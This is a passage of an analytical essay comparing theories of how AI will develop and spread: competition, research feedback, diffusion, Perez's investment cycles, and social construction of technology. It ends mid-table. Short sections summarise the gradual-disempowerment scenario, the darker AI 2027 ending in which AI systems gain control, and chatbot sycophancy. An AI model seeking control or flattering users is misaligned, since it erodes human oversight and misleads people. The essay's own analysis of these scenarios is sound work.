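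He also calls the Mechanize thesis unfalsifiable. Its defenders can say that a technology people gave up was not decisive, and that one that came late was bound to come eventually. This criticism is fair to the essay as written, but the thesis can be made testable by measuring a technology's advantage before anyone knows whether competitors will adopt it. Suppose that some companies let AI agents work unattended and produce the same goods at half their rivals' cost. If the rivals still refused such agents ten years later, and stayed in business without subsidies or legal protection, the thesis would be wrong.

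### What competition rewards

Prices, taxes and laws help to determine what survives competition. Incentives steer invention towards some uses rather than others, which economists call directed technical change. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that the market now steers AI towards replacing workers, and that governments could steer it elsewhere.

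In one of their examples, an airline can buy a system that lets "any kid with a screwdriver" service a plane, or one that helps a trained mechanic diagnose difficult faults. Both keep planes flying, but only the second leaves the mechanic with a skill worth paying for. They sort technologies into five kinds: those that make workers more effective, make machines more effective, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. Only the last kind is unambiguously good for workers.

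They draw on the history of labour's share of income. If technology always favoured automation, this share should have fallen steadily since the Industrial Revolution. It rose in the United States during the first eight decades of the twentieth century and then fell. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing dropped from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. The balance between automation and new work can evidently shift within a competitive economy. This does not prove that anyone chose the balance, because the inventions available after 1980 may have been better at replacing people.

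Their explanation of how firms choose is a greater challenge to the competition theory. Managers may automate to weaken a union, or to cut the high pay that workers with rare knowledge can demand. They may do so even if the firm becomes less productive, as long as the owners' gain exceeds the loss. Developers keep selling automation because they have built their businesses on it, and many in the AI field see a machine that exceeds all human abilities as their highest goal. Speaking of AI that creates new tasks, Acemoglu warned that "this is not the direction that AI is going," according to the Hamilton Project, which published the essay.

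If this is right, competition favors whatever is most profitable under the existing rules, so a less productive technology can win. Governments write many of those rules. They are also big customers, and in the United States public insurance pays for 43% of health spending. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of American hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade.

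In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Gans doubts that governments could tell which AI to favour. Expertise pays well because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people may reduce its value. By that standard, he notes, universal education would not be clearly pro-worker either. He objects to the policy of favouring certain kinds of AI, but technology could still develop in different directions even if nobody knew how to choose well among them.

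Barnett and colleagues agree with Acemoglu and colleagues that AI will assist workers in the short run. They disagree about AI that can do nearly everything people do. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that such AI is close, largely because AI is unreliable. A stethoscope can help a doctor without being infallible, but a robotic surgeon has to work almost every time. This argument applies to fewer jobs as AI becomes more reliable. A government that wanted to keep people in jobs AI could do reliably would have to bear the cost, and competition with other states would limit how much it could bear.

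### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) attributes the gradual loss of control described earlier largely to this same pressure. It argues that economies and states serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, and in the paper's account the more important, is that economies and states cannot function without people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this second safeguard, which nobody designed.

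In this scenario, a company that has people check its AI's decisions is slower than one that doesn't, and may become uncompetitive. Once workers and employers expect a job to disappear, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes replacement easier. As wages fall, consumers have less to spend and so less influence over what firms make. (Labour's share of American national income had already fallen from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016, according to figures used by Acemoglu and colleagues.) Like an oil state, a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It would find it hard to refuse AI, because rival states would gain economic and military power from using it.

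In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people may grow richer while making fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Some obvious remedies move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports everyone out of AI profits, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If a few countries insist on human decisions, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and even these would need international coordination.

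Parts of this scenario have causes other than competition. Rulers may automate the police and civil service because machines do not form independent power bases, and many people take up AI companions because they like them. Both could happen under a world government with no rivals. The scenario also assumes uninterrupted technological progress, as Jedlička objects. Competition itself supports a more specific prediction, that people will lose oversight of AI first in the most contested markets and last in monopolies and protected professions.

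### The trajectory for AI

Suppose several rival firms and states have AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If competition sets the direction, they deploy it unevenly. Firms and armies hand work over to AI fastest where they would soon lose customers or battles if a rival pulled ahead, as in software, finance and weapons. Courts and state schools take longer because they do not lose their funding to a competitor.

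If competition sets the direction, countries and firms converge on the kinds of AI that give them an advantage, but may still differ in everything else. China's open-weight models would either spread because they outcompete closed models or give way to them. If both kinds lasted for decades in the same open market even though one was clearly better value, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

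Nobody controls the overall direction. A company's directors can still switch off its systems, but the company would then lose its business to a competitor, and that loss grows steadily over time. The theory does not predict which company or country will come out ahead.

A crisis changes the speed of AI development. After a serious accident, governments may pause, then resume when they see a rival gaining, while a war makes everyone hurry. To change the direction, a crisis would have to end the competition, either because one state wins outright or because the rivals reach an agreement that each can verify. The second possibility resembles an objection to the Mechanize essay that Kulveit, one of the scholars behind the disempowerment scenario, makes in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He accepts that humanity is poorly coordinated now but sees no reason why it must remain so, and a civilisation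 able to act on purpose could choose among possible inventions.

As for safety, precautions last where they help a firm or state to compete, or where every serious rival has to take them.

### How long competition takes

The theory does not predict timing. American controls on encryption lasted about five years, while the peoples of Mexico went without carts for centuries. Even Barnett and colleagues, who are certain where AI will end up, accept that people can delay that outcome.

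How long competition takes to have its effect depends on the size of the advantage. If a country that lets AI run its firms unattended grew one percentage point a year faster than a rival that requires human approval, its economy would take about seventy years to double in size relative to the rival's. With a ten-point gap, it would take about seven. In the first case the rival could keep its rules for two generations and be somewhat poorer each year than it might have been, while in the second the consequences could fall on a single government. The theory fits both cases equally well. Predicting which is more likely requires knowing how quickly AI improves and how much organisations gain from using it, and competition doesn't explain either.

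Competition between states may still explain why technology is adopted faster in some periods than in others. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two hundred years of technology adoption, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. Leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to pass policies that speed up adoption. If AI gave one country an overwhelming lead, the others might therefore adopt it more slowly than they would in a close race.

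## Theory: research, adoption and investment set the pace

Competition forces people to adopt a technology only when it gives a large advantage, and the size of AI's advantage depends on how quickly it improves and how well people use it. Some economists and forecasters study how AI may speed up the research that improves it. Others study the firms and public bodies that have to learn to use it, while Carlota Perez studies the investors who fund both research and adoption.

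### When AI does the research

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, applies it to software. Let A be the level of AI, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

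The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and it is usually below 1 because teams working at once duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as AI improves. If β is above zero, the same effort yields slower and slower growth because researchers find the easy ideas first.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as laboratories can hire and train researchers. Once AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to A, since better AI on the same computers amounts to more researchers. Substituting A for E gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ exceeds β and slows down if β exceeds λ.

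Suppose λ − β is 0.2. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the tenth about three and a half. Because the times shrink by the same percentage at each step, they have a finite sum, and in the equation A reaches infinity after about 7.7 years. No physical quantity can become infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out must end this acceleration before then.

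If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes three and a half years. Ten doublings make AI roughly a thousand times better, which takes 5.8 years in the accelerating case and 20 years in the slowing case, still far from stagnation. After two doublings, though, the cases are only about three months apart, so it would be hard to tell early on which one was under way.

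Both calculations hold the number of computers constant. If laboratories keep buying computers, research effort grows faster than AI improves, and growth could accelerate even if λ is somewhat below β.

### Which case fits AI

Epoch AI's best evidence comes from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record their tests of proposed changes. The researchers converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. They estimated the ratio of λ to β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Because this is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1, it is weak evidence for the slow case in chess programming and doesn't rule out the fast one.

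The middle estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were above 1. But each came from one average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing papers. The feedback loop also depends on how efficiently a system runs, while the vision data track how efficiently it trains and the reinforcement-learning data track how few examples it needs. A well-known estimate for the whole American economy is about 0.32, so software looks much more favourable to research feedback than research in general. Nobody knows, however, whether AI is above or below the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the wide disagreement among experts to weak data of this sort.

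### How *AI 2027* uses the loop

*AI 2027* turns the loop into a sequence of events. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has AI agents do most of its research by the middle of 2027 and makes progress ten times as fast. It soon has an AI that surpasses every human researcher, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The loop doesn't explain why nobody stops, so the story also relies on the theory of competition, in the form of a race with China.

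AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives the numbers behind the story. It first estimates how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or more computing power for training. It gives a 15% chance that an AI able to replace the best human coder would already match the best AI researcher, and otherwise puts the gap at a median of four years. It then divides these times by the speed-up that AI would provide. At five times the normal speed, four years of work would take less than ten months.

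*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up these estimates and finds that people working without AI would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. The speed-ups shorten this to less than a year in the story, so the timeline depends almost entirely on them. They rise from 5 times for the superhuman coder to 25 times for the superhuman researcher, then to 250 times, and to 2,000 times for superintelligence.

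Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI made 95% of research instantaneous and the other 5% took as long as before, research would go only twenty times faster. For a 250-fold speed-up, no more than 0.4% of the work could go at its old pace. Waiting for a training run to finish could easily take up more than that.

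### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The usual answer is that clever researchers need fewer computers. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* reports that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. In *AI 2027*, tireless AI researchers also watch every experiment and halt the unpromising ones early, which frees computers for the rest. Both points have some merit. But computing power also grew quickly over that period, and Epoch AI suspects that better hardware lets researchers try ideas they couldn't have tried before. The record since 2020 therefore doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve on a fixed supply of computers.

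*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models the objection by splitting research effort into labour and the computing power used for experiments. The result depends on how easily one can replace the other. If labour can largely replace experiments, the earlier condition still holds. If it can't, and the stock of computers is fixed, extra AI researchers soon add almost nothing because they have to wait for experimental results. Effort reaches a ceiling, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(−β), and progress slows for any β above zero.

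Research can escape this limit if better algorithms also make each experiment need less computing power, because the same computers can then run more experiments. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the outcome again depends on whether λ exceeds β. The dispute is therefore largely about how large a useful experiment has to be. Researchers can avoid the limit if they can learn what they need from small models, but not if they have to try each idea on a model as large as the latest one. A laboratory could investigate this by giving similar teams very different amounts of computing power and comparing their discoveries.

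The loop allows a wide range of dates, depending partly on how much forecasters assume AI helps before full automation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

### The trajectory from research feedback

If research feedback dominates, AI improves much faster than people deploy it, at least for a time. A laboratory with limited computing power gains most by using its best systems for research, so it may have little computing power left to serve customers. Deployment then comes late and suddenly, when the systems can reorganise a workplace themselves.

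Firms and countries do not catch up with the leader unless it publishes its work or they steal it. If one laboratory is six months behind another on the same accelerating curve, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as good while a doubling takes a year. Once a doubling takes three months, the same six-month lead makes it about four times as good. Whoever commands the leading laboratory's computers gains control. That could be its directors or a government, and in the darker ending of *AI 2027* it is the AI systems.

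The effect of a crisis depends mainly on its timing. A war that cut off the supply of chips before AI took over research could delay the acceleration by years, but a public outcry that began afterwards might come too late to affect it. Safety depends on alignment working before the acceleration starts, because there would be little time to correct mistakes later.

### Why diffusion takes so long

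Economists who study general-purpose technologies expect a slow start even from a very good invention. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg attributed this to the complementary inventions such a technology needs. A hospital's software supplier gains when AI models improve, and the models' developer gains when the supplier builds something doctors want. But neither collects the full benefit it creates for the other, so each invests less than would be best for both. A bank's spending on AI also helps pay for models that hospitals will use, and vice versa. Once enough industries have invested, each new improvement makes the next one more worthwhile, and progress speeds up.

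The statistics can make the slow start look worse than it is. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a day. Ten of them stop their usual work to redesign procedures, tidy up data and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has built something valuable that national statisticians mostly don't count as output. Later all 100 go back to production and make 120 units a day. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because some of the gain is the return on the uncounted investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this dip and rise the productivity J-curve.

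A low productivity figure is thus poor evidence about AI, because it could mean either that firms are spending time preparing to use AI or that AI isn't much use to them. Researchers would have to count the hours firms spend reorganising to tell the two apart.

### *AI as Normal Technology* and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor based their four stages on this tradition. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan identified a separate measure and set of obstacles for each stage.

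| Stage | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Trials of whether professionals work better with the tool | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Surveys of use | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and customs have to change |

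People often use a measure of an early stage as evidence about a later one. A high score on the bar exam is evidence of progress in methods, but it is weak evidence about legal practice, because lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. Surveys of how many people use AI can mislead in the same way. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

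The later stages also slow down the earlier ones, because developers learn from use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because they have to practise on real roads, where companies can't risk many crashes at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving than chess. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, and medical or economic knowledge often requires experiments on people, which societies limit.

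The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in tests. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about fifty uses of software to inform decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, who is likely to commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

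These examples support the claim that careful users wait for reliability, but they are weaker evidence that adoption will stay slow once AI is reliable. Radiology is better evidence for that. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Employment in the profession is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan finds that radiologists have no known advantage in ability over AI that would explain this. He suspects that a job may be more than the sum of its tasks.

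Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* collects possible replies from people who expect a faster pace. AI's programming skills, unlike its driving skills, can improve in the laboratory, and an AI that became superhuman at programming might pick up general skills that carry over to other work. Factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor, but an AI might adapt to existing jobs. And if established organisations are slow, start-ups or lightly regulated countries could take their business, much as Uber took business from taxi firms that followed the rules.

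The third reply seems the strongest, because a new firm has no old organisation to rebuild. It should apply best to trades that anyone may enter, such as software or advertising, and much less to medicine or law, where a newcomer needs the same licences as everyone else. The second reply has a similar limit, since an AI agent may learn a hospital's procedures from its records but can't give itself legal permission to prescribe drugs. *AI is not normal technology* largely accepts the argument about slow diffusion. It objects to the word "normal", arguing that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, which could be true at almost any speed of diffusion.

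The normal-technology thesis is most vulnerable on research feedback. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and they doubted that such AI would lead to superintelligence. They acknowledged in a footnote to *AI as Normal Technology* that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did begin to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gave this condition more prominence, telling a machine-learning conference that the framework holds unless and until some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He still did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. This conditional claim is more modest and easier to test than a claim that diffusion always dominates.

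### National advantage from wide use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who influenced Narayanan and Kapoor, applies the same reasoning to the rivalry between states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely, even if others invented it, because the benefits come from decades of use in ordinary firms throughout the economy. Spreading it depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and professional bodies that train large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. Ding's view differs from that of many strategists, who assume that a country rises by dominating the newest industries while profits are high.

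Ding's main example is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-building skills across many industries. He also argues that Japan failed to overtake the United States in the late twentieth century, despite its success in electronics, because it was slower to adopt computers in other industries. There are few such cases, and they don't always clearly separate the effects of invention from those of adoption, since American firms also invented much of the computing technology that their country adopted.

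If Ding is right, a government would do better to train technicians and help small firms use AI than to pay for the largest model. His theory assumes that inventions spread abroad within a few years, so a lead in adoption lasts longer than a lead in research. This assumption would be undermined if AI sped up AI research, because a leader that kept its best systems to itself could gain more in a year than its rivals could make up by training engineers.

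### The trajectory from diffusion

If diffusion sets the pace, AI takes decades to change the economy, starting where mistakes do little harm and newcomers can compete. Most countries get similar models but use them differently for a long time because their skills and laws differ. For example, the European Union tends to regulate before harm occurs and the United States afterwards, and neither has to change its approach soon.

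Control remains divided among the organisations that use AI and the agencies that regulate them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They prefer to supervise it through audits, automatic shut-offs and limits on what each system can access. They don't think a person can approve every decision, because that would cancel most of the benefit of using AI.

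A crisis mostly changes the rules of the industry where it occurs. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. The effects can be larger if the public turns against a whole technology, as happened with nuclear power in many countries. Safety comes from liability, regulation and product testing in each industry, and from buyers who avoid what doesn't work.

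### Perez's sequence of boom, crash and golden age

Perez defines a technological revolution as a cluster of related technologies, usually with a cheap input that every industry can use and a new infrastructure for transport or communication. She counts five: the industrial revolution from the 1770s, steam and railways from the 1830s, steel and heavy engineering from the 1870s, oil and mass production from the 1910s, and information technology from the 1970s. Each lasts about half a century or more.

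During the installation period, financiers back risky experiments and the state mostly stands aside. New industries rise while older ones decline, along with the regions that depended on them. Overexcited investors build more railways or cables than anyone can yet use profitably, and then the market crashes. The first owners lose money, but the infrastructure remains for others to use. In the deployment period, manufacturers and other producers take the lead from speculators, and the benefits spread widely in what she calls a golden age.

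The second half comes only if governments create institutions that direct the technology towards broad prosperity, and they usually do so because the upheaval has frightened them. Perez's clearest case is mass production, which began with Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. The crash came in 1929, and in the 1930s Hitler took power in Germany while other countries made bold reforms. The golden age of suburbs and welfare states lasted from 1945 to 1971.

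In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) calls AI a possible third leap within the information revolution, not a sixth revolution. The first two leaps were the microprocessor and the internet, and AI depends on both. She compares AI to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production. Nylon and synthetic rubber transformed one industry after another and ruined countries that had exported the natural materials, but within an economy that oil and mass production had already shaped. She says electricity likewise began as a branch of the age of steel, since generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel.

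If this is right, the world is already halfway through the process. The next crash would clear the way for deployment, and governments should be preparing the rules for deployment now. In a 2025 Financial Times column that The Irish Times republished, Perez said she had never seen a golden age happen without a crash. She also feared that the next one could be unusually destructive, because global debt is high and capital markets have turned to speculative games such as cryptocurrency.

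The turning point in Perez's theory has lasted a very long time. Her 2002 book treated the bursting of the dot-com bubble as the turning point. By 2019, according to Stratechery, she was comparing the present to the 1930s and counting two frenzies with no golden age after either. Her *Articles and Blogs* lists a 2022 explanation for the delay, which gives China and a financial system cut off from production as the main outside causes. These may well be the real reasons, but a theory that allows a turning point to last a quarter of a century can't usefully predict the next five years, even if its order of events is correct.

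### If AI starts a new revolution

Battelle Media's *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* (2025) asks the question that determines which half of the sequence applies. The "big bang" is the event that starts a revolution. If AI's was the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the intervals of the mass-production age would put the crash in about 2038 and the golden age in the mid-2050s. The information revolution was slower. Its crash came in 2000, 29 years after the first microprocessor, and the same interval would put AI's crash in about 2051. On either timeline, a slump in the 2020s would be an early setback, and speculative finance would soon dominate again.

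The advice to governments would also change. Perez would have them leave room for experiment at the start of a revolution, but she wants new institutions and firm direction at the turning point. The same choice arose earlier over digital technology, which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee described as the start of a new machine age. *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution* disagreed with them and argued that past golden ages depended on policies that suited the stage.

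Perez's definition doesn't settle whether AI starts a new revolution. AI still runs on microprocessors and reaches its users through the internet, which favours her view that it belongs to the current one. But cheap machine reasoning could be the kind of input that every industry can use, with data centres as the new infrastructure. Perez notes that steel and electricity served an older revolution before they became central to later ones, and she imagines AI combining with biotechnology and new materials in a sixth. Strong research feedback would make a new revolution more likely, but it would cast doubt on her timetable, which she drew from technologies that depended on people to improve them.

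### The trajectory from investment cycles

In Perez's own version, deployment is uneven until a crash, then broad for two or three decades. Firms everywhere converge on the same new way of organising production, but states may build very different institutions around it, as they did in the 1930s. Financiers and a few giant companies hold control before the crash. Afterwards, governments and organised citizens can take much of that control, as earlier generations did through antitrust laws and welfare states.

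Perez's view of crises differs most from that of the competition theorists, who expect a shock to change the speed of AI development but not its direction. She sees a financial crash as the main opportunity to change direction. If that opportunity is missed, she expects more inequality and autocratic populism. Her theory doesn't explain what would make AI systems obey people, but it implies that the strictest rules for their owners will come after a crash.

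### Observations that would separate the theories

All three theories could fit the events of a single year, but they make different predictions about the years that follow. The table gives four tests of those predictions. Its column for research feedback assumes the strong version of that theory, in which very capable AI also overcomes the obstacles to its own adoption.

| What to measure | Research feedback | Diffusion | Investment cycles |
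|---|---|---|---|
| Time per doubling of AI's efficiency on a fixed stock of computers, over the three years after AI takes over all AI research | Shrinks | No prediction | No prediction |
| Share of work outside software that AI does unattended, at the end of the same three years | Most of what the law allows | Small, and growing slowly | No prediction |
| Gains from a powerful new model one year after its release, in firms that have not reorganised | Close to those in firms that have | Far smaller | No prediction |
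| A broad rise in productivity by 2035 with no financial crash before it | Quite possible | Unlikely so early | Ruled out |

The first two tests have to be interpreted together. If doublings speed up while work outside the laboratories hardly changes, research feedback is real but Narayanan and Kapoor are right about its effects. If doublings slow down even though AI does all the research, the feedback is too weak to support *AI 2027*, whatever happens in the economy.

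Economists could test the third without waiting for AI to take over research. They could compare firms in the same trade that start using the same model on the same day, some of which have already rebuilt their work around AI. The comparison would be fairest if firms were chosen at random to get help with reorganising, because well-run firms tend both to reorganise early and to gain more from any new tool. If the gap between the reorganised firms and the rest narrowed with each new generation of models, that would support the view that AI can adapt itself to the job.

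Perez's theory can be fully tested only after a crash. Suppose AI companies lose more than half their market value before 2030 and new investment largely stops. Perez would expect governments to write new rules and ordinary firms to increase their use of AI quickly over the next decade or so, helped by data centres that earlier investors had paid for. Diffusion theorists would expect use to grow at about the same gradual pace as before, because they don't think a shortage of data centres was holding it back. Believers in research feedback would expect what happened next to depend on whether the leading laboratories could still afford to run their computers. If use grew quickly without new institutions, Perez would be right about the bubble but wrong that a golden age requires them.

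## Theory: social groups and established systems shape the outcome

Anyone who tests how fast AI improves and spreads assumes that people already agree on what it is for. Many historians and sociologists of technology think this agreement needs explaining. Some study the people who argue over a new machine, and others study the established systems it has to fit into. Few people outside universities share their outlook. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, nearly every influential American who discusses AI, from Senator Bernie Sanders to computer scientists, describes it as an independent force acting on society.

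### The bicycle before anyone agreed on it

In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel. Athletic young men saw it as a way to impress ladies, while women saw a machine that caught their skirts and threw them off. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* calls these the "Macho machine" and the "Unsafe machine" and treats them as different artefacts, although they were the same physical object.

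The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the bicycle the standard example of the social construction of technology. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that successful and failed beliefs need the same kind of explanation. A sociologist following this rule can't say that physicists believed in X-rays because X-rays exist, but believed in N-rays, which turned out to be imaginary, because of wishful thinking. Likewise, a historian can't explain the modern bicycle's success by saying that it worked better. Riders disagreed about what a bicycle had to do well.

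The researcher first identifies the relevant social groups, whose members see the object in the same way. For the bicycle, these included sports cyclists, tourists, elderly men, women and people who objected to cycling. Each group had its own problems with the bicycle, and different makers offered different solutions. The researcher then asks how the disagreement over the design ended. As *The Social Construction of Technology* explains, design work stops when the relevant groups accept that the object works for them.

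Pinch and Bijker describe two ways of reaching this point. In rhetorical closure, somebody persuades the groups that a problem no longer exists, for example by advertising a high bicycle as perfectly safe. The other way is to redefine the problem. John Dunlop offered his air tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to make, and sports cyclists didn't mind vibration. Then it turned out to be faster. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, people accepted the tyre as a way to gain speed, and after 1898, at the end of a nineteen-year process, they took the low bicycle with a diamond frame and air tyres for granted.

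Anyone with a stopwatch could check which tyre was faster, but the groups decided that speed mattered. Social construction is therefore best at explaining why people use one test of success rather than another. It adds much less where everyone already wants the same thing, as armies at war do.

Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, objects that Pinch and Bijker say too little about what makes a group relevant. This is a serious weakness, because a historian who chooses the groups after learning which design won can explain any winner. The historian can also leave out people who are affected by the machine but were never consulted.

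### What a chatbot is for

Conversational AI has not reached closure. Employers buy it to process documents, while many people talk to it for companionship. Clinicians worry about it because some heavy users have developed delusions or become suicidal. In one experiment that Jedlička describes, children grew attached within days to robots that couldn't even speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away.

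Chatbots also tend to agree with their users too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. A lonely person may take this for kindness, a psychiatrist may see it as a danger to a patient with delusions, and a lawyer who wants a contract checked for flaws will see a defect. These groups would design different products. The lonely user wants a system that remembers past conversations and keeps talking for as long as they like, whereas the psychiatrist might want one that ends the conversation after an hour.

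The argument could end in either of the ways the bicycle argument did. A company might add a warning message and advertise the problem as solved. Or a country short of carers might give companion chatbots to old people who live alone, and the attachment that alarmed parents would become the reason for buying them. Social construction predicts that countries will settle on different products if the balance of power between parents, carers' unions and AI companies differs from country to country.

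Groups also argue about AI as a whole. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps that would not agree on what counts as safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk, sees AI as a threat to human survival and wants an international halt or strict limits. The investor Marc Andreessen sees AI as an engine of growth and regulation as the enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms such as bias and surveillance, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

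Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three outlooks present AI's course as already fixed and so narrow the choices that governments consider. Their summary of the third manifesto doesn't fit this conclusion well, because a right to refuse AI makes sense only if AI's course is still open. One manifesto per group is also a small sample, but the comparison shows how a group's idea of what AI is leads to the policy it wants.

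### Why large systems become harder to steer

Thomas Hughes studied large systems such as electricity supply, which he defined to include managers, banks, regulators, engineering schools and public opinion as well as turbines and cables. Such a system grows unevenly, and inventors concentrate on whichever part has fallen behind. Hughes (1991) gives the example of ships in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. Iron hulls and electric motors disturbed the magnetic compass just as longer-range guns made accurate readings more important, so Elmer Sperry and others invented the gyrocompass. In AI, the part that lags might be the supply of electricity or people's ability to check what AI produces.

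While a system is young, politics can shape it. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had one large, cheap electricity system, but greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 types of supply. A Londoner might make toast, light an office and read at home with three different kinds of electricity. The difference between the cities came from Parliament, which since 1882 had protected the power of parishes and counties to regulate their own supply. British engineers were just as good as American ones. Hughes thought such cases showed that people can tame technology. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with him, includes another example, the small-town councils that held up British electrification for years.

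London also partly supports the competition theory, because its power was expensive and Parliament created a national grid in 1926. Local politics kept British electricity different for only about forty years.

Later a system gains momentum. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* lists Hughes's phases as invention, expansion, growth, momentum and style, and notes that they overlap. By the momentum phase, companies have invested heavily in the system, thousands of people have built careers on it, and other businesses depend on it. Because society shapes a system early on and the system shapes society once it matures, Hughes thought that technological determinists and their critics were each describing a different stage of the same system.

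Momentum therefore implies that AI is easiest to steer early. Suppose a rule requires each hospital that uses AI to record every decision the AI makes, at a cost of $100,000 per hospital. The rule costs $1 million in total if ten hospitals use AI, but $500 million if five thousand do, and five thousand managers then have a reason to ask for an exemption. The cost per hospital may also rise, since by then other software will rely on the system that needs changing.

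Jedlička calls early decisions about AI "foundational imprints" if they leave traces in later systems. They include whether a developer releases its models for anyone to run, what text it trains them on, and whose instructions take priority. Some imprints may last longer than others. A company can replace a model within a year, but a data centre, a power line or a hospital's way of working may last for decades. If momentum works as Hughes described, changing a chatbot's manner should remain fairly easy, but changing who owns the computers, or bringing people back into work that firms have reorganised around unattended AI, should become very hard.

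People also know least about the technology they are steering when it is at an early stage. Jedlička mentions fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after whole economies depended on them. Momentum also doesn't last forever. Sovacool and colleagues extend Hughes's account to mature systems, which may go through reconfiguration, contestation and decline. The theory doesn't predict when these phases will happen, so a government can't use it to calculate how long it has left to act.

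### Four pathways from one theory

Frank Geels's transition theory also covers established systems, but it focuses more on how they end. The transport futures that he and Boelie Elzen wrote in 2002 included no conditions for determining which future would occur. *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) supplies some: how strongly the landscape (wider conditions such as war or demographic change) presses on the regime, whether innovations in the niches are ready when it does, and whether those innovations compete with the regime or help it.

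An innovation is ready if its makers have settled on a main design, powerful organisations back it, its price and performance are improving, and it has more than 5% of the market. Geels and Schot expect the regime to carry on unless it comes under outside pressure, even if radical innovations exist. If it does come under pressure, they expect one of four pathways.

| Pathway | Condition | Historical example | Who ends up in charge |
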